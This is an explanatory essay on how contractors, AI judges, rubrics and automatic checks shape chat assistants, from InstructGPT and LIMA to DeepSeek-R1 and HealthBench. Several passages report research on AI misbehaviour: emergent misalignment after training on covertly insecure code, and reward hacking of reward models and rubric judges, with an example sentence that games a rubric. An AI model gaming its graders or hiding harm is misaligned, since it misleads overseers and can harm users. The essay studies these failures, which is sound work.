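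OpenAI did not answer when asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, but it pointed to a help page after the report appeared. OpenAI states on one of its help pages that authorised staff and outside service providers may access content to improve its models unless the user has opted out. But a person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably had no idea "some contractor somewhere" was analysing their conversations.

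Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that the company misled people about how private their conversations are, and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of them without consent. In the European Union, removing names may not free a company from its duty to inform people. Constantin points to a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that this duty applies when the company collects the data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify anyone from it. A court or regulator would still have to decide whether a help page is sufficient notice.

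Privacy settings also affect which conversations the model learns from. OpenAI doesn't train on conversations from business accounts by default, and it excludes temporary chats and the conversations of users who opt out. People who discuss their health or their marriage with ChatGPT have more reason than most to use those settings. If many do, contractors will see fewer of the conversations in which bad advice could do the most harm.

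## How training carries over to prompts no one anticipated

InstructGPT's contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to about 33,000. Combining 1,000 topics, ten audiences and ten lengths in requests like "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old" gives 100,000 prompts. The model usually answers what people type, even though nearly all of it is new to the model.

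There are three main explanations. The first is patching, in which people notice bad answers and replace them, so the model does well only where someone has already been. The second is elicitation, in which fine-tuning brings out abilities the base model already had and teaches it a style of answering. The third is that training adds new abilities. They lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | A reworded question | A task missing from the training data | The effect of more examples |
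|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Often fails | Fails | Fixes only the questions covered |
| Elicitation | Usually works | Works if the base model had the ability | Small after the first thousand or so |
| New abilities | Usually works | Works if it draws on what training taught | Continued gains, even on problems the base model never solved |

More than one of these can be true, since a model may learn its manners one way and its mathematics another.

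### The claim that people were rewriting GPT-3's answers

In January 2022 Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College, published some of GPT-3's silly answers. He had asked four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. Two of the answers were yes, one was no, and one was that it depended on whether he had a TV. When he asked twice more on 18 March, both answers were a sensible no. Smith had read that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT. In *The AI Illusion* (Mind Matters, 2022), he concluded that these contractors were correcting GPT-3's answers by hand.

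Smith's best evidence came from questions he had just made up. On 18 March GPT-3 answered that a box is easier to catch than an angry cat because boxes are larger. A day later it gave a different reason, that a box doesn't move. When he asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, it first answered that this depended on the situation, and the next day it chose the match. But when he asked whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire, it gave another evasive answer. He took this as confirmation that people had fixed the answers only to the exact questions he had asked.

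The statistician Andrew Gelman publicised the claim on his blog. An OpenAI spokesperson then told the reporter Katyanna Quach that the company "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Smith said he had been mistaken, and Gelman changed the title of his post and added a correction.

OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default for customers on 27 January, so the improvement Smith saw between January and March probably came from a change of model.

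The overnight changes are harder to explain. Chance accounts for some of them, because the software draws each token at random. When another user repeated the campfire question several times, one answer was that either a match or a bat would do. But someone else repeated Smith's question about adding sour milk to grape juice, with the randomness at its maximum, and kept getting the answer Smith had received on the second day. OpenAI may have updated the model or its default settings that week, which would explain the changes even if no one there had read Smith's questions.

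A model's output about itself is poor evidence of how it works. *Soylent AI is…people!* (Mind Matters, April 2022) describes asking GPT-3 whether humans or AI were answering. GPT-3 replied that humans were, and in later replies that they were an unpaid team choosing from pre-written responses. The author believed this, but people wrote most of the text in which somebody answers questions, so "humans" is a likely continuation. The model also tended to go along with leading questions. It first answered that OpenAI didn't need to rebrand its platform, and a few questions later that it should.

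Smith was right that contractors had influenced the answers. By April, the default version was text-davinci-002. According to a comment in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that summarises OpenAI's documentation, OpenAI had fine-tuned it on demonstrations written by people and on model answers that contractors had rated 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives a similar description. The contractors had done this work before training. Training on it changed the model's parameters, which affect its answers to every prompt, whereas live editing would have improved only the edited answers.

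### Testing with similar questions

The blogger Scott Alexander ran a better test of patching in *My Bet*. He gave a newer version of GPT-3 prompts on which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had shown earlier models failing. By his own marking, it correctly answered between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and four and a half of six that the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried a similar prompt for each one and found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand.

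Alexander doesn't print the similar prompts, so readers can't check his claim. But he and Smith used two of the same prompts and got different results. For a prompt about a dining table too wide for a doorway, both received sensible completions, but Smith's was to serve dinner in the dining room and Alexander's was to remove the table's legs. If someone had stored a good answer, both should have received it, unless the stored answer changed in between.

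Alexander attributes the improvement to models having become bigger. The newer version had probably also been trained on contractors' data, so his test can't separate the two causes.

Scientific American's *ChatGPT and Other Language AIs Are Nothing without Humans* argues for a milder form of the patching view, that a model needs human feedback on each topic even when the web has good information about it. Its evidence is a small test in which ChatGPT summarised *The Lord of the Rings* with only a few mistakes but badly garbled *The Pirates of Penzance* and *The Left Hand of Darkness*. But people have written far more about Tolkien's novel than about the other two works, so the base model probably knew its plot better before any feedback. The essay gives no evidence that contractors rated more answers about the novel.

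### New customers, code and other languages

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers who had supplied none of the training prompts. It still clearly beat GPT-3, including when the judges were contractors who had produced no training data. This rules out simple memorisation of answers, but the test is fairly easy because new customers ask for many of the same things, such as stories and advertisements.

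Code and other languages were a harder test because more than 96% of the training data was in English and very little of it was code. InstructGPT could still answer questions about programs and write a French story when asked in French. Ouyang and colleagues give hand-picked examples but no success rates, and report that the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

GPT-3 could do the same tasks with more careful prompting, which suggests that the training drew out abilities the model already had. Pretraining had taught the fine-tuned model French, and the contractors' data had taught it to treat a request as something to carry out, apparently without much dependence on the language of the request.

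How well training carries over also depends on the range of prompts it includes. FLAN and T0 are two collections of public language tasks, such as classification and translation, with written instructions added. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the full-size GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

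InstructGPT had also gone through reinforcement learning, so those figures exaggerate the effect of the prompts. A fairer comparison is with OpenAI's model trained only on demonstrations, which FLAN beat 29.8% of the time and T0 26.8%. Training on 13,000 varied prompts therefore worked better than training on a million examples of more standard tasks.

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons why OpenAI's demonstrations worked better than public collections of tasks. The first is that public collections favour tasks that software can score, which made up only a small part of what customers asked for. The second is that such collections are hard to make as varied as real requests. But OpenAI's demonstrations were also closer to the test. Some used prompts from the same group of customers, and others used prompts that contractors had based on customers' stated plans. The result therefore doesn't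 show how much variety would help with prompts unlike anything in either set.

### Fine-tuning on a thousand examples

If fine-tuning mainly brings out existing abilities, it shouldn't need many examples. The superficial alignment hypothesis, named in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users.

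They tested it by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter base model on exactly 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Of these, 750 came from question-and-answer sites, how-to articles and a forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote 200 more and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks. They wanted varied prompts but answers in a consistent style.

Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 65% of the time against OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had been trained with RLHF. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. Crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. LIMA tended to beat a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

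Zhou and colleagues also graded some answers themselves. LIMA met the requirements of 44 out of 50 prompts, but 43 of the 50 resembled a training example in format. On 20 prompts with unfamiliar formats, such as writing stand-up comedy or ordering a pizza, it failed four times. Its failure rate was slightly higher on these prompts (20% versus 12%), but with so few prompts the difference could easily be chance.

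Some behaviours carried over better than others. LIMA could hold a coherent conversation although none of its training examples had more than one exchange, and adding 30 conversations to the training data made it much better at this. Only 13 training examples dealt with harmful or toxic requests. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It had the most trouble when that intent was implicit. Learning which requests to decline seems to take more examples than learning to sound helpful.

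The range of prompts mattered here too. A smaller model did better when trained on 2,000 questions from many forums than on 2,000 how-to articles, whose prompts all have much the same form. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two sources also differ in other ways.

### Which tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined the effect of post-training token by token. They had Llama 2-Chat answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable next token. At every position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, then checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

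The chat model's token was also the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time, and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the rest reflected style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and the beginnings of apologies. Factual words mostly stayed the same. In an answer about a dog breed, the base model already ranked "Chihuahua" first. The two models differed most near the start of an answer. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could finish the answer fluently.

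This fits the made-up "People flew to the moon" example, in which the base model mainly needed training to start answering and then to stop.

But the percentages understate the change. The base model always had the chat model's text to continue from, so the test didn't measure how far its own answer would have diverged. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 places where the base model would probably have written something else, and any of them could have changed the rest of the answer. A single token can also decide whether an answer begins with "Yes" or "No".

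Lin and colleagues then tried replacing fine-tuning with a prompt, called URIAL, that contains general instructions and three worked examples. The answer in each example starts by acknowledging the question, then lists the details and ends with a summary and any warnings. On a set of 1,000 instructions, two strong base models given this prompt matched or beat their fine-tuned counterparts. GPT-3 with its best preamble had done clearly worse than InstructGPT, so better base models may need less fine-tuning.

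Presentation accounts for some of URIAL's success. Lin and colleagues rewrote its worked examples because they found that people often disliked the answers plain examples produced, even when those answers contained no factual errors.

### Training on answers without questions

In 2024 Hewitt and others removed the instructions from the fine-tuning data and trained base models only on the answers. The models still learned to follow instructions, and won roughly 43% of comparisons against models trained on both instructions and answers. A model can hardly learn which answer belongs to which question from answers alone, so it must already have learned that in pretraining.

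Training on one kind of request also carried over to others. Models fine-tuned only on requests for poems could write recipes, and the recipes weren't in verse. Hewitt and others got a base model to follow instructions by adjusting its probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules made an answer more likely to end as it got longer, discouraged repetition, and raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts.

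These models were worse than properly trained ones, so the full data still helps. But three rules are too few to correct thousands of answers individually, and they contain no knowledge of cooking.

### Copying an assistant's style

Human preferences can make elicitation look more successful than it is. In 2023 Gudibande and others fine-tuned base models on large numbers of ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers at first rated the imitations as about as good as ChatGPT. But tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving showed that the imitations had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style while closing little of the gap on tasks that their training data didn't cover well. Starting from a better base model improved the imitations, but adding more imitation data barely helped.

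This supports Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis that ability comes from pretraining, but weakens part of their evidence. They too relied mainly on crowdworkers' preferences, so some of LIMA's good results against much stronger assistants may have been due to style.

Gudibande and others also found that imitation could work for a specific task if the data focused on that task. Demonstrations can therefore teach a model something new, but mostly in the area they cover.

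### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

OpenAI wrote in 2022 that its training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. It argued that this training could add only a limited amount because it was so short compared with pretraining. That argument is weaker for recent reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which receive much longer reinforcement learning.

Researchers test for new abilities by letting the base model try a problem many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

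$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A base model that has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the base model can solve a problem within 256 attempts, training that makes it succeed on the first attempt may only have made an existing ability reliable.

In 2025 Yue and others made this comparison for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checks did better on the first attempt. With enough attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more of the problems. The following made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen:

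| | Base model, one attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | Trained model, one attempt | Trained model, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 5% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Problem B | 1% | 92% | 0.01% | 3% |
| Average | 3% | 96% | 45% | 51% |

Training has made the model far more useful by concentrating its attempts on a method that solves problem A, but it has also nearly eliminated the unusual attempts that sometimes solved problem B. Reinforcement learning reduces the variety of ordinary answers in a similar way.

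Other experiments from 2025 suggest that training can add new abilities. Liu and others trained a small model for much longer, on a wider range of tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt. Yuan and others taught a model a set of made-up operations on text, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two. It then solved longer combinations that it hadn't seen in training. Fine-tuning on correct solutions didn't produce this ability. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also argues that reasoning may be less superficial than the studies of style and format suggest.

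Some of this dispute is about what counts as having an ability. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so in a strict sense reinforcement learning only raises the probability of answers the base model could already have written. But if each token of a correct 500-token proof has a probability of one half, the base model will write that proof about once in $10^{150}$ attempts, which is too rare to count as being able to prove the theorem. Suppose a model has an ability if it succeeds at least once in a few hundred attempts. By that standard, Yue and others' results suggest that ordinary training mostly makes existing abilities reliable, while the longer and more targeted experiments suggest that training can also build new skills from old ones. The first attempt matters most to users, because they rarely have the time or the means to check 256 answers.

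### The assistant as a character

Another account treats the assistant as a character. To predict web text well, a base model has to imitate many kinds of writer, including patient teachers, bored teenagers and cranks. On this view, post-training makes one character, a knowledgeable and polite helper, much more probable than the rest. The model can then answer an unfamiliar prompt by writing what that character would write. In 2023 Shanahan and others described chat assistants as playing a role, and in 2026 Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic set out a version of this account they call the persona selection model.

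Good evidence of this carryover comes from an experiment where it was harmful. In 2025 Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. In another version, the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class, and the malicious answers largely disappeared. The code was just as insecure in both versions, but the assistant appeared willing to harm people only in the first.

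The account could also explain why GPT-3 answered that it was a team of humans. Before ChatGPT, nearly every helper in the training text was human, so a model playing a helper would tend to describe itself as human. This is a guess, and the leading questions alone may explain the answer.

One objection is that the account can explain almost anything after the fact. Someone can attribute any good answer to the helpful character and any bad one to some other character, so the account is useful only if it predicts which answers will change. It also explains tone and willingness better than skill, because a model can imitate a mathematician's manner without being able to find a proof. Long reinforcement learning is a further problem because it rewards whatever scores well, and so could produce habits that no writer in the pretraining text had. Marks, Lindsey and Olah leave open how completely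 character explains an assistant's behaviour.

The assistants also make errors unlike those of the characters people usually write about. They can make progress on hard open problems in mathematics and then miscount coffee mugs, which few experts in human writing do.

### How consistently current models answer simple questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this unevenness with 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the test covers both repeated attempts at a question and small changes to it.

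The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeats and variants, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. One of the other models scored only 18.6%.

Some of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. All five models scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, so they had the abilities the questions required but didn't use them every time.

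These results also undermine Smith's argument about the box and the match. A model can answer one question and fail a slightly changed version without anyone having corrected its answer to either, whereas Smith took such a failure as a sign that someone had corrected the model's answer to the original.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with those involving text and symbols, presumably because reasoning can't recover a detail that the model misread in the picture.

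Kelly and colleagues built each family of questions from one that at least one of five models had got wrong in at least one of four attempts, so the error rates are probably higher than for ordinary requests of similar difficulty. But each question has a definite answer that software or a person can check. Most requests to an assistant have no such answer, so inconsistent responses to them are much harder to notice.

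## AI feedback, rubrics and automatic checks in place of human ratings

If a program can check an answer, it can supply the reward during training, so no person has to rate it. For requests without a checkable answer, developers can have an AI model choose between two answers or grade one answer against a rubric. All three methods replace some of the contractors' ratings, but each still depends on something that people wrote or judged.

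### Written principles in place of harmlessness ratings

Anthropic's early assistant learned to refuse bluntly because its red-teaming data rarely included a good reply to a harmful request. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this without asking people to label any answers as harmful. They wrote short principles, which they called a constitution, and had language models apply them.

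In the first stage, a model writes its own demonstrations:

1. A model trained with human feedback only to be helpful receives a red-teamer's prompt, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi. It complies and recommends an app.
2. The program picks one of 16 principles at random and asks the model to criticise its answer. The model points out that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
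3. The model rewrites the answer, now advising against hacking and warning of legal trouble.
4. The program repeats the last two steps with newly drawn principles, for four revisions in all.

The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on the revised answers and ordinary helpful ones. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised nearly as well without them.

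The second stage replaces contractors' comparisons with a model's. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful prompt, and another model is given a principle and a multiple-choice question about which answer fits it better. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". If the judging model gives answer A a probability of 70%, the reward model trains on that figure as if seven in ten contractors had chosen A.

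Asking the judge to reason step by step made large models better at choosing, but it also pushed their probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and the trained assistant then gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, this capped the target gap between two scores at about 0.4.

The AI judge supplied 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness, but people still supplied all 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, or 43% of the total. Red-teamers also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model wrote the other 140,000 or so from examples.

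Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels, and it almost never gave evasive answers. But the experiment changed what counted as a good answer as well as who judged it. For the final tests, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones, an instruction that the people who made the older labels never had. New human labels made under that instruction might have closed some of the gap. The method's main practical advantage is that rewriting its 16 principles takes far less work than collecting new labels.

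Over-optimisation remained a problem. After too much training, the assistant gave overly harsh replies or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

A constitution also replaces tens of thousands of ratings, which nobody can summarise, with 16 principles that anyone can read. But the researchers wrote those principles in what they describe as a fairly ad hoc way, and doing so gave them more influence over what the assistant treats as harmful than any single crowdworker had before.

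### A direct test of AI labels against human ones

Unlike Anthropic's experiment, the one Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) describe in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* isolated the effect of replacing human labels with AI ones. They had PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, judge answer pairs that people had already judged. They then trained one small language model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and asked people to assess the results.

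| | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people liked summaries and helpful replies from the model trained on AI labels about as much as those from the model trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining both kinds of label did no better than human labels alone, though they tried only a few ways of combining them.

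The AI judge agreed with the human choice on 78% of summary pairs at best, and on about 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. Lee and colleagues compared the 78% with an estimate that people agree with each other 73% to 77% of the time on summaries. That comparison makes the AI judge look better than it should, because they had kept only the summary pairs on which the human rater was confident.

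AI labels can be useful even when they often differ from human ratings. Labels from the smallest version of PaLM 2 matched human preferences on only 62.7% of summary pairs, yet people preferred the model trained on them to the starting model 68% of the time. Random errors partly cancel out over many labels, as they do with contractors' labels.

Systematic errors don't cancel out on their own. AI judges, especially small models, can favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues had the judge compare each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and averaged the results. This offsets position bias because each answer gets the favoured position once, but it doesn't correct a bias towards longer answers, which favours the same answer in both orders.

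In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge's score has three parts:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long or sycophantic answers, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Averaging repeated scores from the judge reduces only the noise. Reinforcement learning can raise the score by increasing $B$ without improving the answers.

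A small number of human labels can reveal an AI judge's bias. Suppose the judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. People judge 400 of those pairs and prefer the longer answer in only 60%, while the AI judge prefers it in 70% of the same 400. The judge therefore overstates the preference for length by about ten percentage points, give or take five, and the developer can correct the average of the other 9,600 labels. The 10,000 AI labels alone would give a precise but wrong figure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes recent work that gives mathematical guarantees for combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones.

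Lee and colleagues did not recommend AI labels for fields such as medicine, law and employment, where they think trained human experts following strict policies should remain the gold standard.

### Demonstrations written by models

AI models can also write the answers that other models imitate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to write training data, mostly where software or a second model could check it.

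For programming, Llama 3 wrote solutions, and Meta ran them and gave the model the results. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first, and the model then corrected them. To get more examples in less common languages, Meta had the model translate programs from common ones, such as Python into PHP, and used software to check that the translations ran.

An explanation of a program is harder to check than the program itself, because an explanation can't be run. Meta had the model write documentation for an existing program, then write a program from that documentation alone. If the second program matched the first, the documentation had probably left out nothing important. A model graded how well the two matched, and Meta kept the examples with the highest grades. This and similar methods produced about 1.2 million conversations about code.

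Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to judge coding answers. Each answer could earn one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only those with both. Benchmark scores unexpectedly fell at first, because the filter had mostly removed difficult prompts. The researchers then revised the answers to the hardest prompts until those answers earned both points.

Model-written examples also suit long documents, since reading 100,000 tokens to write a few questions is slow and tedious. Meta relied mainly on such examples for long-document training, and found the best balance between long and short tasks when they made up 0.1% of the fine-tuning data.

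The fine-tuning data for languages other than English shows how small the visible human share can be:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Existing language datasets, rewritten as conversations | 44.2% |
| Translated solutions to reasoning problems | 34.6% |
| Model answers selected by a reward model | 18.8% |
| Examples from linguists and native speakers | 2.4% |

The 2.4% understates what people contributed. People also wrote the prompts for the selected model answers, and people's choices trained the reward model. Meta avoided translating ordinary conversations because translated text tends to keep English phrasing and cultural assumptions. It made an exception for maths, where the language is simple.

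Meta relied much more on people to teach Llama 3 to use search engines and other tools. A single request might require the model to search, read the results and do a calculation, so annotators chose between two versions of each message and could edit one if both had major problems. Meta first taught the model the basics with model-written examples, so annotators had less to correct.

### Rewards from automatic checks

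A verifiable reward doesn't require a judge of quality. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested this approach with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a base model that it trained by reinforcement learning without any demonstrations. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two rewards, one for a correct result (a final answer that matched the known one or a program that passed its tests) and one for separating the reasoning from the answer in the required format. DeepSeek avoided reward models for these tasks because it had seen language models exploit them during long training.

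The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), doesn't need PPO's second network for predicting rewards. It has the policy answer each question 16 times and compares the answers with each other. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers earn 1 for being correct and the rest earn 0, leaving out the format reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the group gives the model nothing to learn from. The questions therefore have to be hard enough for the model to fail sometimes, but not always.

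R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning became much longer, and it increasingly went back over its own steps, although nobody had shown it how to do this.

R1-Zero still depended on some human feedback, though. DeepSeek noticed that the web pages used to pretrain the base model included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, which contractors had helped train. People had also written the questions and the correct answers. For some of the programming contests used later in the project, DeepSeek had a model write the tests, then used contestants' correct and incorrect submissions to find out which tests worked.

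### What automatic checks did not teach

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The reward depended on the final answer and its format, so a muddled explanation in two languages got the same reward as a clear one. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions.

To build a more usable model, DeepSeek-R1, the company started again from the base model and trained it in four steps:

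1. It fine-tuned the model on thousands of example answers. R1-Zero had generated the reasoning, and software had kept what was correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of it in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and annotators checked the results.
2. It trained the model by reinforcement learning on automatically checked questions, with an extra reward for reasoning in the right language.
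3. It fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
4. It ran reinforcement learning on both kinds of request, using reward models for the general ones.

The scores after each step show which step each ability came from. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a required format. ArenaHard uses an AI judge to compare answers to more open-ended requests.

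| | AIME 2024 | IFEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| R1 after step 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| R1 after step 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| R1 after step 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 after step 4 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

Step 2 is the most informative because it used almost nothing but automatic checks. It added 15 points on AIME but only 0.3 on IFEval, and the ArenaHard score fell by almost 4. Training the model to solve more maths problems apparently did little to make it better at doing what a user asked. The example answers in step 1 made the model far better than R1-Zero at following instructions, but much worse at maths.

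The jump on ArenaHard in step 4 probably overstates how much the model improved. DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 comparisons that another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, made using a judging prompt in ArenaHard's format, so the training was close to the test. Public votes on Chatbot Arena are better evidence. A week after its release, R1 tied for first place with models from OpenAI and Google in the style-adjusted ranking.

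The stage meant to capture human preferences therefore also used AI judgements. DeepSeek tried to limit bias in these judgements by asking DeepSeek-V3 about each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. It also dropped pairs without a clear winner and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length. It used the resulting rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because training on them for longer led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

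DeepSeek concludes that teaching a model to reason depends more on hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power than on large-scale human annotation. For writing and other tasks without a reliable check, it had people create fine-tuning data and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

### Turning expert criteria into a reward

Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to requests where no single answer is correct. In a made-up example, a doctor writes the prompt "My two-year-old has a fever. What should I do?" and four criteria, each weighted by importance. An AI judge marks which criteria each answer meets.

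| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the warning signs that need urgent care | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Does not suggest aspirin | 5 | Met | Met |
| Says that the dose of medicine depends on the child | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests giving fluids | 2 | Met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **12/16 = 0.75** | **11/16 = 0.69** |

The reward is the weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight:

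$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that a verifiable reward is a special case of a rubric, in which the only criterion is that the answer is correct.

The doctor works on each prompt once, and the judge can then grade any number of answers to it. The rubric also shows why an answer scored badly, so another doctor can dispute a criterion or its weight.

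HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, uses this method for testing. It has 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by physicians, and an OpenAI model marks the responses. Whether an AI judge marks as reliably as a person depends on the model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading 2026 models with human graders on medical and science criteria. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, where 100 means perfect agreement with the graders. This is in the range reported for agreement between human experts on HealthBench and a similar test.

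Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics for training. In one experiment they trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts in different ways and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on experts' answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's overall score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
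| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics did about as well as rubrics a model wrote from a good reference answer. Rubrics the model wrote without the reference answer did about 4 points worse, barely better than giving the judge the reference answer and no rubric. Expert knowledge clearly mattered, but a reference answer could supply it as well as a rubric could. Training only to imitate experts' answers gave the lowest score.

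A fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness and correctness, also did poorly in the main experiments, and each prompt needed its own rubric.

The comparison somewhat favours rubrics because the test also uses rubrics. In the paper's main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the results, so we can't tell from the scores whether the answers are better or are just the kind GPT-4o-mini rates highly.

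### How models game a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this. They trained the same small model with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and had three leading models mark the answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they counted the criteria that the small model newly satisfied according to its own judge but that all three leading models rejected.

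| Training judge | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Most of the apparent progress by the end of training with GPT-4o-mini was therefore false. The model's reward kept rising, but its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

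The judges made the same kinds of mistake, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In about a third of these mistakes, the criterion required two things and the answer had only one. In about a fifth, the answer only mentioned the right topic. Adding "Watch for warning signs and call a doctor if you see any" to answer B about the child's fever could exploit this. The sentence names no warning signs, but an error-prone judge might accept it, and the reward would rise from 0.69 to a perfect 1.

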